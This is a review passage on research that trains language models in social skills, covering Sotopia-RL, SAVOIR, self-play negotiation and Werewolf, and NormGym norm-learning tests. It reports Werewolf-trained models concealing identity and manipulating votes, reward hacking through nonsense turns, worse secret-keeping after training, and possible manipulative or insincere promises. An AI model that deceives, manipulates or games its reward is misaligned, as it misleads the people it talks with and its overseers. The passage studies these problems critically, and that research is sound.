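The method calculates the value v(S) of any set S of Mia's remarks by keeping those remarks and Benjamin's replies to them, having models continue the conversation twice, and averaging the resulting scores. Goals count for 50% of each score, relationships for 30% and knowledge for 20%. In the published example, v is 5 with none of Mia's remarks, 7.5 with only the five-minute proposal, 6.8 with everything except that proposal, and 8 with all four. The proposal adds 2.5 points on its own but only 1.2 when added to the other three remarks.

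The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint gain, averages such contributions over every order in which the remarks could be added:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where n is the number of remarks and the sum covers every set S that leaves out remark i. Mia's four remarks get 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.3. These add up to 3, which is exactly the difference between having all her remarks and having none. SAVOIR then rescales them to 0.8, 4.2, 10 and 0.

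The two methods can score the same remark differently. If Benjamin would have agreed anyway, GPT-4o might still rate Mia's proposal as decisive, whereas SAVOIR would give it little credit before rescaling. Sotopia-RL also gives lower rewards throughout a conversation that ends badly, while SAVOIR's rescaling, as the example applies it, gives the best remark a 10 and the worst a 0 regardless of how the conversation went.

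The number of possible sets grows from 16 for four remarks to 65,536 for sixteen, so SAVOIR samples at most 200 sets per conversation and estimates the rest. Some of the simulated conversations also make little sense. For example, if the method deletes Mia's first offer but keeps her "how about this", she appears to improve on an offer she never made. The Shapley rule guarantees a fair division of the values, but the values themselves come from a model judge and two simulated continuations.

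SAVOIR scored 7.18 on the hard set with GPT-4o as the partner. Feng and colleagues call this a 7.5% improvement over Sotopia-RL, which scored 6.68 when they repeated it. Yu and colleagues had published a score of 7.17 for Sotopia-RL, and they give 7.39 for the same pairing in another table. Sotopia-RL's results therefore span 0.7 points, which is more than the gap between most of its rivals. Comparisons within a single set of experiments are more trustworthy, and in Feng and colleagues' experiments each part of SAVOIR raised the score on its own. Simulation raised it from 6.68 to 6.89, and the Shapley rule raised it from 6.68 to 6.96.

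### One model in every role

In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a single model play every role in a conversation and learn from all of them at once. The same weights produce both a buyer's lines and a seller's, for example, with different instructions for each, and GPT-5 scores each role at the end. After each turn, a second network estimates how well the role will do. Roughly, a turn earns credit if it raises that estimate, and the method then divides the credit among the turn's words. Spreading the final score over every word in one step had made training unstable.

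When a buyer and a seller haggle, one's gain is often the other's loss, so self-play scores may not rise even if the model improves. The researchers therefore had the trained model hold 100 conversations with its untrained version, and did the same with Sotopia-RL's model. Their model did moderately better on the SOTOPIA scores it had trained on, and its lead was larger on skills not directly rewarded in training, such as empathy and seeking compromise. Using the same weights for both roles may have encouraged compromise, because the model learns from both roles' rewards, and a deal worth 6 to each side yields more in total than one worth 9 to one side and 2 to the other.

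Self-play taught different skills in Werewolf, a party game in which a few players secretly belong to the werewolf team and the rest try to vote them out. The only reward was for winning, with a deduction for players eliminated early. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72% when the trained model played them. Werewolves that survived to the end had concealed their identity in 59% of cases, compared with 35% for those voted out, and had manipulated votes in 43% of cases, compared with 26%. Deception was therefore associated with survival, but these figures don't show how much of it training added, because they don't compare the model before and after training. Since the rules of Werewolf allow lying, a developer who used the game to teach social skills would still have to make sure that the model didn't lie elsewhere.

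The game also led to clear reward hacking, where models earn reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. One team always wins, however badly everyone plays, so training can reinforce nonsense. For example, models repeated the game's instructions or mixed several languages. The researchers first trained the model on games between human experts, then used GPT-5 to cancel the reward for unnatural turns, and stopped training when too many turns failed this check. Without these measures, training easily collapsed.

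### Planning before speaking

Some useful remarks bring no immediate progress. A buyer who asks about a chair's condition before naming a price is no closer to paying $80, so a reward for immediate progress would discourage the question. In *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2026), the model first reasons about the situation and writes a strategy with an aim for the current turn. It then writes its reply from that strategy, without access to the earlier reasoning.

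During training, the model writes several replies based on the same strategy, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimates how far each one advances the goal. If the variance of these estimates exceeds a threshold, the replies with the highest estimates get the highest rewards. If the estimates are nearly equal, the differences may only be scoring noise, so the reward depends on how well each reply follows the strategy. The method also penalises repetition. The strategy gets a separate reward for its predicted outcome, its completeness and the progress made by a reply based on it.

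Asking the untrained model to plan in this way hardly changed its score on the hard set (5.91 with planning, 5.90 without). Imitating expert conversations raised the score to 7.11, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 7.65, so about two thirds of the gain came from imitation. Reinforcement learning on the strategies alone reached 7.45, compared with 7.20 for the replies alone.

The table compares goal scores with GPT-4o as both partner and judge. AMPO, from *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025), learns how much to reason before each reply.

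| Model or method | Hard set | Full set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 5.90 | 6.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.64 | 8.42 |
| GPT-4o | 6.97 | 8.19 |
| Sotopia-RL, as repeated for the SAVOIR paper | 6.68 | 8.31 |
| Sotopia-RL, as first published | 7.17 | 8.31 |
| SAVOIR | 7.18 | 8.42 |
| AMPO | 7.50 | 8.60 |
| Strategy, then reply | 7.65 | 8.78 |

Every method below GPT-4o in the table uses the same small Qwen model. The commercial models were already old by 2026, so the table doesn't show that small trained models beat current large ones. Feng and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o1 and four other reasoning models, which all did worse than SAVOIR, and suggested that deliberate reasoning may interfere with social skill. But the two methods at the bottom of the table both have the model reason before it replies, so reasoning seems to help when the model has been trained to use it in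 conversation.

### Getting one's way and behaving well

A seller who keeps quiet about a crack in the chair can more easily get $90, which raises his goal score. Only the social-rules score could penalize him for it, and Sotopia-RL doesn't train on that score. On the hard set, it was −0.06 both before and after reinforcement learning, on a scale that goes down to −10. Either the models rarely break norms in these scenarios or the judge rarely detects it. The second explanation is plausible because GPT-4's ratings agree only weakly with people's on this dimension.

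On the full set, the secrets score fell from −0.09 to −0.61 after Sotopia-RL training, and to −1.31 with the goal's weight doubled. Doubling the goal's weight also lowered the social-rules score, to −0.28. Doubling the weight of knowledge had similar effects, so the pursuit of goals isn't the only cause. Zhou and colleagues note that telling a secret can also build trust. Still, someone who looked only at the overall average, which rose from 3.55 to 3.94 with Sotopia-RL's usual weights, would miss the drop in the secrets score.

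SOTOPIA's conversations also end before anyone has to keep a promise. In one of the successful remarks that Jiang and colleagues quote, the speaker proposes fried chicken tonight and promises a salad bar tomorrow. They count such promises as a social skill, but a model that never intends to keep them scores as well as one that does. A simulation could correct this by having the same characters meet again and remember what they agreed.

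Training also made the Sotopia-RL model more talkative. Its remarks averaged 77 words, up from 37 after imitation alone, and its conversations averaged 19.6 turns, up from 14.4. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model hasn't collapsed into short, formulaic replies. But conversations were limited to 20 turns, so the average also means that hardly any ended early, even though good manners include knowing when to leave.

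Human raters confirmed that Sotopia-RL improved goal completion, but their scores showed a smaller gain than the model judge's. Four members of the team rated 28 conversations per method without knowing which method had produced each one. Sotopia-RL led the older SOTOPIA-π by 0.97 points in GPT-4o's ratings (7.81 to 6.84) and by 0.48 in the human ratings (5.89 to 5.41). Its lead over training on goals alone was 0.60 in GPT-4o's ratings and 0.09 in the human ones. In the SAVOIR study, five experts gave SAVOIR's replies 4.06 out of 5 and Sotopia-RL's 3.41, but they were rating how strategic the replies were. The top mark went to replies that combined tactics such as anchoring, framing and timing, so a polite but manipulative reply could have earned it.

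Yu and colleagues argue that their model didn't learn to exploit its judge or its partner, noting that it kept its lead over the imitation-only model with five different judges and five different partners. This rules out a trick that works on only one model, but not one that exploits a weakness language models share, such as a preference for long answers. The lead varied a lot by partner, from 1.48 points with GPT-4o to 0.17 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. SAVOIR's goal score was nearly 18% lower against Gemini 3 Pro than against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

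There is little evidence of transfer to other tasks. The Sotopia-RL model got 86% right on a set of common-sense moral questions, the same as before reinforcement learning. Practice therefore changed how it acted in conversation but did not measurably improve this kind of moral knowledge. Its probability of continuing a text in a toxic way fell from 78% to 50% under ordinary instructions, but hardly fell under hostile instructions.

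Yu and colleagues warn that real use could bring manipulation or deception that current tests miss. Wang and colleagues recommend against training for emotional persuasion and say they reward completing tasks rather than influencing people. But the task in a negotiation is to influence someone, and a goal score doesn't distinguish a good argument from a guilt trip. Human partners could tell the difference, but none of the trained models in these four studies interacted with one.

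## Learning the unwritten norms of an unfamiliar group

When a model practices with simulated partners, it mostly rehearses manners that were already in its training text. A new care home worker, by contrast, has to learn the home's own unwritten rules, such as who may change the television channel and how residents line up for snacks. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a test of whether AI systems can learn such rules from how others behave and react. The best model tested both followed an unfamiliar norm and finished its task in about half of the trials. Another 2026 study found that models that picked up a group's norm often also copied its members' irrelevant habits.

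### The case against teaching every norm in advance

Groups have norms about nearly everything. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading the Room* that the freedom to choose one's own books is as much a norm as a ban on blasphemous ones. Norms differ between groups, they can shift within a single series of meetings, and members often fail to put them into words. Malle and colleagues' lists showed that even within one society, most of what people should do in one setting doesn't come up in another.

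Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell add an argument based on contracts in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Suppose someone gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million selling things online. The agent must decide what to charge during a shortage, which suppliers to avoid, and whether to hire a warehouse worker with a criminal record. The owner's instructions can't cover all of this. A human manager would fall back on laws and shared norms, but these have gaps too, so the manager has to predict how other people would judge a case nobody has judged yet.

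This argument is weaker for familiar American norms, which language models already predict well, and for local norms that a member can state. Learning on the spot is therefore best suited to local or recent rules that members enforce without thinking to mention them.

### Classification and enforcement by third parties

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay defines normative competence as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviours and adjust future actions. Each step can go wrong. If a guest at a club dinner puts his phone on the table in the middle of a long story and the others go quiet, he has to notice the silence, work out whether the phone or the story caused it, and change the right one. Wynn and colleagues note that real sanctions are often this uninformative. Online communities, for example, tend to ignore or remove a post without explaining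 why.

The definition rests on an account of norms that Hadfield developed with the political scientist Barry Weingast. Hadfield and Weingast focus on why people punish, and why they all punish the same things, whereas most theories of norms focus on why people comply. They start from punishment because self-interested people will avoid whatever others reliably punish. Punishment includes mockery, criticism and exclusion. It must come from third parties, people whom the violation did not harm, and they must act on the group's standard rather than their own grievance.

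These third parties can coordinate only if they share a classification of behaviour as punishable or not punishable. In a small group, the classification may exist only in what members do and say to one another, so a newcomer can learn it only by watching and asking. In a larger group, people disagree more about unclear cases, which creates demand for an authority, such as a court, to settle them. Hadfield and Weingast argue that people will enforce its decisions only if those decisions are reasonably stable, clear, general and impartial.

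Nobody has fully explained why people take the trouble to punish violations. They may have an innate taste for it, or they may fear punishment themselves if they let one pass. Hadfield and Weingast suggest a third motive, signaling continued support for an order that might otherwise collapse.

The account implies that an AI system needs to predict separately how the group would classify an act and whether anyone would do something about it. The two predictions don't always match. For example, everybody may use a telephone in a dining room where a sign forbids it, while using one in a dining room without a sign may end the conversation.

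### Arbitrary norms

Many rules that groups enforce, such as dress codes and greeting rituals, have no direct effect on anyone's welfare. Researchers call these "silly rules", but people punish breaking them as seriously as breaking useful ones. Wynn and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that group punishment can stabilise almost any rule.

These arbitrary norms may still be useful. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield argued in 2019 that they let newcomers find out easily whether a group enforces its rules. Theft may be too rare for a newcomer to see how members respond to it, but a dress code comes up every day. If members reliably object when someone breaks the dress code, they will probably object to theft too. In 2022, Köster and colleagues supported a related claim with simulations in which artificial agents learned to enforce and obey a ban on poisonous berries better when their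 community also banned a harmless kind.

Arbitrary norms are also useful for testing whether a model can learn norms from a group. A model that whispers in a simulated library may have learned to do so from novels. But if it starts opening every message with the invented word "gramblix" among agents who require it, it must have learned this from them, since the norm doesn't appear in any novel.

### The theory of appropriateness

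Joel Leibo and colleagues offer a rival account, the theory of appropriateness. Hadfield and Weingast's model assumes that people weigh consequences and avoid what others would punish. Leibo and colleagues argue that people mostly act without such calculation. People ask, in effect, what a person like them does in a situation like this, and their brains complete a pattern learned from experience, much as a language model continues a text. Sanctions still matter, because what a group encourages and discourages is part of the pattern. The theory also treats standards of rational choice as norms that themselves need explaining.

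The two accounts imply different designs. On Hadfield and Weingast's account, a machine needs some representation of what the group punishes, separate from what its members merely do. On Leibo and colleagues' account, a system that completes patterns well already has the right kind of mechanism, and its success depends on whether it has learned the patterns of sanctioning as well as those of behaviour. Developers can test either design with a habit that members share but never enforce. A machine that has learned only patterns of behaviour will copy the habit, whereas one that has learned what the group punishes can safely ignore it.

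### Inferring a rule from conduct

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes a program that works out a group's rules by explicit calculation. The program assumes that the group shares a set of rules and that most members obey them while pursuing their own interests. If members keep passing up something they would normally want, a rule may be stopping them.

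The program starts with a list of candidate rules and gives each a low probability. For each rule, it works out what a self-interested agent would do if the rule were in force, and so how likely the observed behaviour would be. It then updates its belief with Bayes' rule:

odds after = odds before × P(behaviour if the rule holds) / P(behaviour if it doesn't).

For example, suppose that a hungry passer-by takes an apple from a neighbour's tree half the time if no rule forbids it, and one time in twenty if a rule does. Seeing one passer-by leave the apples alone multiplies an observer's odds that a rule exists by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. After five such observations, the odds are about 25 times higher, even though nobody has mentioned a rule or punished anyone.

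Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the program in a simulated world with apple orchards and a river that gets polluted. Three experienced agents followed five rules, one of which required agents in the cleaner role to clean the river once it was more than 30% polluted. The newcomer had 68 candidate rules to choose from. After 300 steps, it had accepted an average of 83% of the rules in force, whereas earlier methods that learned from rewards alone needed millions of steps.

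The program also accepted many rules that nobody followed. Only 32% of the rules it accepted were real, and only 6% were when the agents followed just one rule. In one case, it inferred that moving was forbidden when the river was more than 55% polluted, because the cleaner never let the river get that dirty and so nobody had moved in those conditions. It also judged each rule separately, so evidence for a ban at 30% pollution counted towards a ban at 40%. It made the opposite mistake with a rule that the farmer must pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay him and often failed, so the program judged the rule unlikely to exist.

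These experiments contained no sanctions, but the same formula can include them. Suppose a group sanctions 90% of violations and never sanctions anything else. An act that would break a rule then goes unpunished one time in ten if the rule exists, and every time if it doesn't. Each time the act goes unpunished, the odds that the rule exists are therefore divided by ten.

| Unpunished breaches seen | Probability of the rule, starting at 50% | Probability of the rule, starting at 99% |
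|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 90.8% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 49.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 9.0% |

Even a learner that begins almost certain of a rule should give it up after a few independent breaches. The breaches count for much less if the same popular member commits all of them, or if nobody else is in the room.

A sanction is strong evidence that a rule exists. If members also frown for no reason at 1% of harmless acts, a frown multiplies the odds of a rule by 90. But it does so for every rule the act would have broken, so the guest with the telephone has reason to suspect both a rule about telephones and a rule about long stories. He can test the two rules separately by watching how members react when someone else does only one of these things.

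### The NormGym test

NormGym tests language models on this kind of inference. The newcomer and five to nine other agents move around a grid that represents a place such as a café. The newcomer has two goals to complete in order, such as reaching a seat and then leaving. A hidden norm applies to everyone. Any agent can break it, but a red cross then appears over that agent for one step. The newcomer earns 10 points for each goal and loses 20 for each violation.

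There are 50 norms in four families:

- **Access** (12 norms) concerns where agents may go, such as a ban on leaving by the left door.
- **Procedure** (11) concerns how or when they may move, such as only on even-numbered turns.
- **Coordination** (16) consists of ways of queueing, such as a line that bends one step to the left.
- **Allocation** (11) concerns who gets what, such as which seats are for agents in orange shirts.

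The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café. At each step it chooses a move and writes down what it thinks the norm is and how confident it is. At least one other agent breaks the norm during this period, so the newcomer always has something to learn from. Li and colleagues then freeze the newcomer's final belief and test it in three new episodes in the café and three in a different place. They arrange each episode so that the shortest route to the goals breaks the norm. Joint success requires reaching both goals without any violations, so an agent can't succeed by standing still.

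The table gives joint success in per cent. The first five columns are for the café and the last is for the unfamiliar places.

| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms | All norms, new place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
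| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Best human for each norm | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |

Four smaller open models scored between 0% and 3.3% in the café. The tasks themselves were easy for the strongest models, and Claude Opus 5 achieved 95.7% of its goals when violations didn't count.

GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always followed the norm when it knew it, so most of the 47-point difference between its two rows comes from failing to learn the norm rather than failing to apply it. Scores fell only slightly in unfamiliar places, which suggests that what the models did learn was a rule rather than a route around one café.

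Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, about four people per norm, and Li and colleagues report only the best result for each norm because they wanted to check that people could solve the tasks at all. The human figure therefore doesn't show how well people usually do, and taking the best of four attempts would raise a model's score too. The ranking of the models is also less certain than it would be with 150 independent café episodes, because the three episodes for each norm depend on the same learning period and final belief.

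Li and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a separate small network from scratch for each norm, with a million steps of experience each. The better of two designs reached 12.7%. Without penalties, the networks achieved nearly all their goals in the café but usually broke the norm on the way. With penalties, they waited on more than half of their steps, and in about a fifth of the episodes they only waited. Penalties may lead a learner to stop acting if it cannot work out which behavior caused them.

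### What the models learned from

To find out which evidence improved the models' beliefs, Li and colleagues used a judge model to compare each written belief with the true norm. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then hardly at all, although the models went on breaking norms and seeing sanctions. Beliefs improved most after a model's own violations, less after it saw others sanctioned, and almost not at all after it saw others behave acceptably. Human participants reported relying mainly on watching others, or on both watching others and their own experience.

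In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol decided that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, it saw other agents make 173 such moves, none of which was penalized. It kept this belief until step 96, when it was penalized itself. NormGym penalizes every violation, so one unpenalized move was enough to refute the rule. Even if only one violation in ten were penalized, seeing 173 unpenalized moves would divide the odds that the rule existed by about 80 million.

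Part of this failure may come from how the test presents evidence. The model's input covers the last ten steps, plus up to five older steps with a sanction. It omits older moves that went unpunished, so GPT-5.6 Sol never had all 173 in view, though it would have had about 30 at a time. The paper's appendix describes a prompt that states the newcomer's own sanctions in words but shows other agents' sanctions only in the picture. The main text, however, lists everyone's sanctions among the data that the environment provides in symbolic form. If the appendix describes the actual input, the models may neglect other agents partly because they have trouble reading the small red crosses in the picture. A version of the test that described every sanction in the same way would settle this.

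The models also believed in rules that didn't exist, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's program did. Claude Opus 5 often listed four or more rules in its final belief. According to the model judge, 43% of its rules had no basis in the norm, and another 29% only repeated the instructions. In one café it correctly described a queue that bent to the left, but added a compulsory exit route and several areas to keep out of. NormGym doesn't penalize extra rules unless they block the way to a goal, so a model with very cluttered beliefs got the best score. In a real group, a newcomer who followed several imaginary taboos would seem odd and might be less useful.

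The judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models tested. Thirty people reviewed a sample of its belief accuracy ratings and agreed with about 70% of them, but they saw the judge's explanation before answering, which may have swayed them.

### Training a model to learn norms

Li and colleagues then tried to improve a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They used 33 of the norms for training and held out the other 17 for testing, and they trained a separate version of the model for each family. They compared four exercises, all based on records of what had happened so far: choosing the norm from a list, choosing an acceptable next move, judging whether another agent's proposed move would break the norm, and a mixture of the last two.

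| Training | Joint success on held-out norms | Goals achieved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Choosing the norm | 3.9% | 33.3% |
| Choosing a move | 2.0% | 43.1% |
| Judging others' moves | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Choosing and judging moves | 13.7% | 44.1% |

The best result, 13.7%, is seven successes in 51 episodes. Part of the gain may also come from an earlier stage of training, in which every trained version except the one that only judged moves imitated successful episodes by other language models. The comparison doesn't include a version trained only by this imitation.

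The model did much better on the exercises themselves. Training on judgement raised its accuracy on held-out norms from 53.4% to 79.9% (guessing would give 50%), so it had learned to judge a move from a record of other agents' behaviour. But when it entered a community as a newcomer, its stated beliefs still barely changed after it watched others. It didn't use the skill unprompted, much as larger models can state that a car must be at the car wash but still recommend walking there. Li and colleagues conclude that new training methods may be necessary, though results from one model of this size are weak evidence of how the same exercises would affect a stronger one.

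### Exclusion from a debate

Wynn and colleagues studied norms of conversation instead of movement. In their test, three language-model agents discuss difficult multiple-choice questions over several rounds. Two background agents share their reasoning only with agents that follow the community's norm. The third agent is a newcomer that must learn the norm, and it runs on a much weaker model, Gemma 3 4B. If its message breaks the norm, the others reply "No response." Learning the norm benefits the newcomer because its answers improve a great deal when it can read the others' reasoning.

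The 48 norms include using a lightning-bolt emoji, writing exactly three paragraphs, and replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal". Across 50 questions, the newcomer at first mostly watches the other two talk, and later mostly takes part.

A newcomer that only had a record of its last ten discussions hardly ever learned the norm, even when the experimenters used a version of Claude Sonnet. Wynn and colleagues then added what they call a normative module, a second model that edits the newcomer's message before it goes out. They tried four designs:

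- **Direct Edit** reads conversations between the background agents and makes the message resemble them.
- **Infer + Edit** first writes down the norm in a sentence or two, then edits the message to comply.
- **Contrastive** compares messages that got an answer with messages that didn't, and looks for what separates them.
- **Theory of Mind** keeps notes on what the newcomer believes the norm to be and on what each background agent seems to believe, and combines them into a revised guess.

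All four designs helped, but the results depended heavily on the model that ran them. Gemma 4 31B complied with the norm 68.5% of the time on average, compared with 35.8% for Qwen3 8B and 34.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Direct Edit, the simplest design, did best, averaging 61.4%. Infer + Edit reached 63.3% with Gemma but only 5.9% with Qwen, because a wrong description of the norm spoils every edit that follows.

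Wynn and colleagues take the failure of memory alone as evidence that models need a special component for norms. But the modules were also told that there was a pattern or a hidden norm to find, whereas the newcomer was told only to keep the discussion going if others refused to engage. A fairer comparison would give the newcomer its memory and a sentence saying that the group has an unstated rule.

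Some failures had little to do with inferring the norm. Norms that required inserting a symbol or phrase were the easiest, with 60.8% compliance, while norms that required an exact count reached 17.2%. A model may correctly infer that it must use "true" exactly twice and still use it the wrong number of times. The editing instructions for the Contrastive module also specified plain text without special characters, although many norms required a symbol or an emoji. This may explain why that module never complied with some of those norms.

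### Copying habits along with norms

In a further experiment, the background agents had personal habits that nobody enforced. For example, the norm might require a smiley face while one agent also wrote in lower case. Wynn and colleagues counted how often the newcomer copied these habits. The better a module followed the norm, the more habits it copied, and many modules copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. In one case, where the norm was to include a lightning bolt, the Theory of Mind module inferred that every message must contain a lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the word "velmish".

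Children also copy pointless actions, often because they take them to be norms, but they copy less when copying puts them at a disadvantage. To see whether models would do the same, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and gave the background agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. They told the newcomer and its module about the limit. Answer accuracy and compliance with the norm both fell steeply, by more than half for Gemma 4 31B. They infer that the modules kept copying and ran out of words, because the drop was largest for the modules that had copied most before.

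Direct Edit's copying is hardly surprising, because it is told to match the patterns in the conversations and its instructions don't mention sanctions. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules provide better evidence, because they are given both kinds of message and told to find the rule that separates them. They copied somewhat less than Infer + Edit, but still a good deal.

A newcomer could solve this problem with a few experiments. Suppose a message with the lightning bolt, the star, "side" and "velmish" has received an answer. The newcomer leaves out the star next time and still gets an answer, so the star isn't required. It then leaves out each of the others in turn, and only the message without the lightning bolt gets no answer. The newcomer has identified the norm with four messages, only one of which was refused. Wynn and colleagues recommend building systems that ask this kind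 of question, namely whether the group would still have sanctioned a message without a given feature.

NormGym included a similar test and found much less copying. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse on the other two, which forbade using a particular door, and in one of them it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way.

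Several differences between the studies could explain the contrast. NormGym measured success and stated beliefs, not copying, so a newcomer that paused after every move could still get a perfect score. It also used only norms that the model had already mastered, which are probably the ones with the clearest evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol is also a much stronger model than those that ran the modules in the debates. The feedback differed too. A red cross appears as soon as an agent makes a forbidden move, whereas "No response" follows a message with dozens of features that might have caused it. Nobody has yet run the same model in both settings, so it isn't clear which of these differences matters most.

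### Groups with bad norms

A system that can learn any group's norms can learn those of a gang, or of an office where everyone hides losses from the auditors. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan saw a harmless version of this when they put together agents that started with no norms but were motivated to obey any they inferred. The agents settled on rules that were mostly useless. The researchers note that the same motivation can also keep harmful rules going. Olson's argument about luck applies here too, since such a system behaves well only if it happens to join a decent group.

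A system can learn a norm without obeying it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay distinguishes normative competence, the ability to predict what a group will classify as wrong and punish, from normative compliance. A system that recognises an office's norm of hiding losses can refuse to follow it or report the practice, while one that misses the norm may go along without noticing. This leaves open how to decide when the system should comply. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest relying on learned rules in familiar situations and reasoning about a rule's purpose in new ones, but their experiments don't test this idea.

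The essay also points out that larger groups limit the norms of smaller ones. In the United States, a religious community is allowed to shun members who dress immodestly, but not to physically abuse children. A system that also learned the wider society's norms and gave them priority would have grounds to reject those of the gang and the office. This doesn't help if the wider society is unjust. Hadfield and Weingast's theory explains what makes an order stable, and an unjust order can be stable for a long time. The essay therefore requires institutions to respect everyone's equal worth and respond to the people they govern, a moral standard it adds to the theory rather than derives from it.

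A further reply comes from Adam Smith, who thought that a moral person tries to avoid deserving blame, even when nobody would blame them. Such a person imagines how the impartial spectator, a fair and well-informed observer, would see their conduct. In one of the essay's scenarios, an elected official urges a retailer to drop a supplier who opposed the official's re-election, and an AI agent that chooses suppliers sees the message. An agent that only predicts punishment may well drop the supplier, but considering a fair observer's view would give it a reason not to. However, the spectator judges by the community's standards and may share its prejudices.

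The essay goes further and proposes that AI agents should help enforce norms, for instance by refusing to do business with firms that flout the law. Otherwise, people who deal mostly with machines would have less reason to behave well. Mistakes about norms would then do more harm, because a newcomer that observes an imaginary taboo inconveniences only itself, but one that enforces it punishes people who have done nothing wrong. While models still invent as many rules as Claude Opus 5 did in NormGym, it would be safer for them to report apparent violations to a person than to impose sanctions themselves.

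## Putting the lessons in order

A newcomer to a group meets its easy and difficult norms all at once, but a teacher can put them in order, for example by teaching students to be quiet in a library before teaching the exception for a fire. Researchers call this curriculum learning, usually citing a 2009 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, and most researchers order the lessons from easy to hard. In experiments on small language models, reordering the training text has changed test scores by several percentage points. But the orders that seem natural to people, such as children's books before encyclopaedias, haven't helped consistently, and the experiments tested language skills rather than knowledge of norms.

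### The developmental case

Children acquire their abilities in a rough order, and some researchers think machines should too. Stefik and Price (2023), in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, propose building AI systems with bodies that start with a few innate abilities and learn the rest by acting in the world and dealing with people. They describe a sequence of what they call competences:

1. perceiving, understanding and handling objects
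2. pursuing goals through several steps, and discovering abstractions
3. curiosity
4. imitation
5. imagination, coordination and play
6. communication and language

One argument for ordering lessons is that each competence makes later ones easier to learn. By the time a child walks, she has learned to push herself up, sit, crawl and stand, and when she moves one leg forward she notices that it stops her from falling. In a social example, a toddler called Macer is building a tower of blocks when his father comes to a closet with his arms full of presents. Macer gets up and opens the door. To do this, he has to see that his father wants to put the presents inside, that he needs both hands to hold them, and that some will fall if he lets go. Macer presumably learned that objects fall by stacking blocks, so his ability to help depends partly on what he already knows about physics.

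Later, on the playground, children tease one another and learn that other people have different goals and that not everything they hear is true. Stefik and Price think that experiences like these teach people whom to trust. A language model, by contrast, is trained on text without information about who wrote it or whether it is reliable.

They admit that no developmental system had progressed beyond the abilities of a child too young to toddle. The systems lacked gestures and other nonverbal communication, speech, reading and writing. Without these skills, a system can't learn what people teach each other, including social norms, so the sequence is still only a plan for teaching norms. Stefik returned to the subject in a 2025 article in AI Magazine. *Creating "Human-Compatible" AIs* lists the questions that article takes up, including why service robots need so much knowledge and why models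 built from experience might be better than language models or manual programming.

Language models complicate this argument because they learned in nearly the opposite order. GPT-4.5 can estimate American opinion on everyday manners without ever having stacked a block, so the early stages aren't necessary for knowing norms. Those stages could still matter for applying norms. A system that had moved things around for years might not forget that the car has to be at the car wash. However, a short instruction to set out the task also corrected that mistake in many trials, so simulating an infancy may take more effort than the problem requires.

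Stefik and Price stress that babies develop many competences at the same time, and think this works better than perfecting one at a time. A course that requires the learner to pass each level before starting the next resembles school more than infancy.

### Infant milestones as an exam

In Machine Common Sense, DARPA (2018) planned to judge AI systems by the milestones of early childhood. *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (Gunning, 2018) lists milestones for the first 18 months of life in three areas: objects, agents and places. For example, infants learn that hidden objects still exist, and that people have goals and can't see everything. They also learn to keep track of where they are. The last milestone for agents is helping someone who clearly needs it, as Macer does.

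Gunning suggested three levels of test for each milestone. At the first level, the system watches a video and signals whether the events match what it expected. This copies a method psychologists use with babies, who look longer at events that violate their expectations. At the second level, the system meets a new object, agent or place and has to learn its properties. At the third, it has to solve a problem.

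*Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence* (Moore, Oakes and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which an object crosses a room and passes behind two screens. In the implausible version, it fails to appear in the gap between them. Other versions have no screens, and the object briefly vanishes as it moves. The testers also varied whether the object moved straight across, came closer or went further away, or flew through the air, and whether the system had seen it in training. This gave 24 combinations, so they could tell whether a system had trouble with hidden objects, unfamiliar shapes or curved paths.

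The testers supplied a program for making practice scenes, but it produced only plausible scenes and left out some of the shapes and movements in the tests. A system therefore had to generalise to do well.

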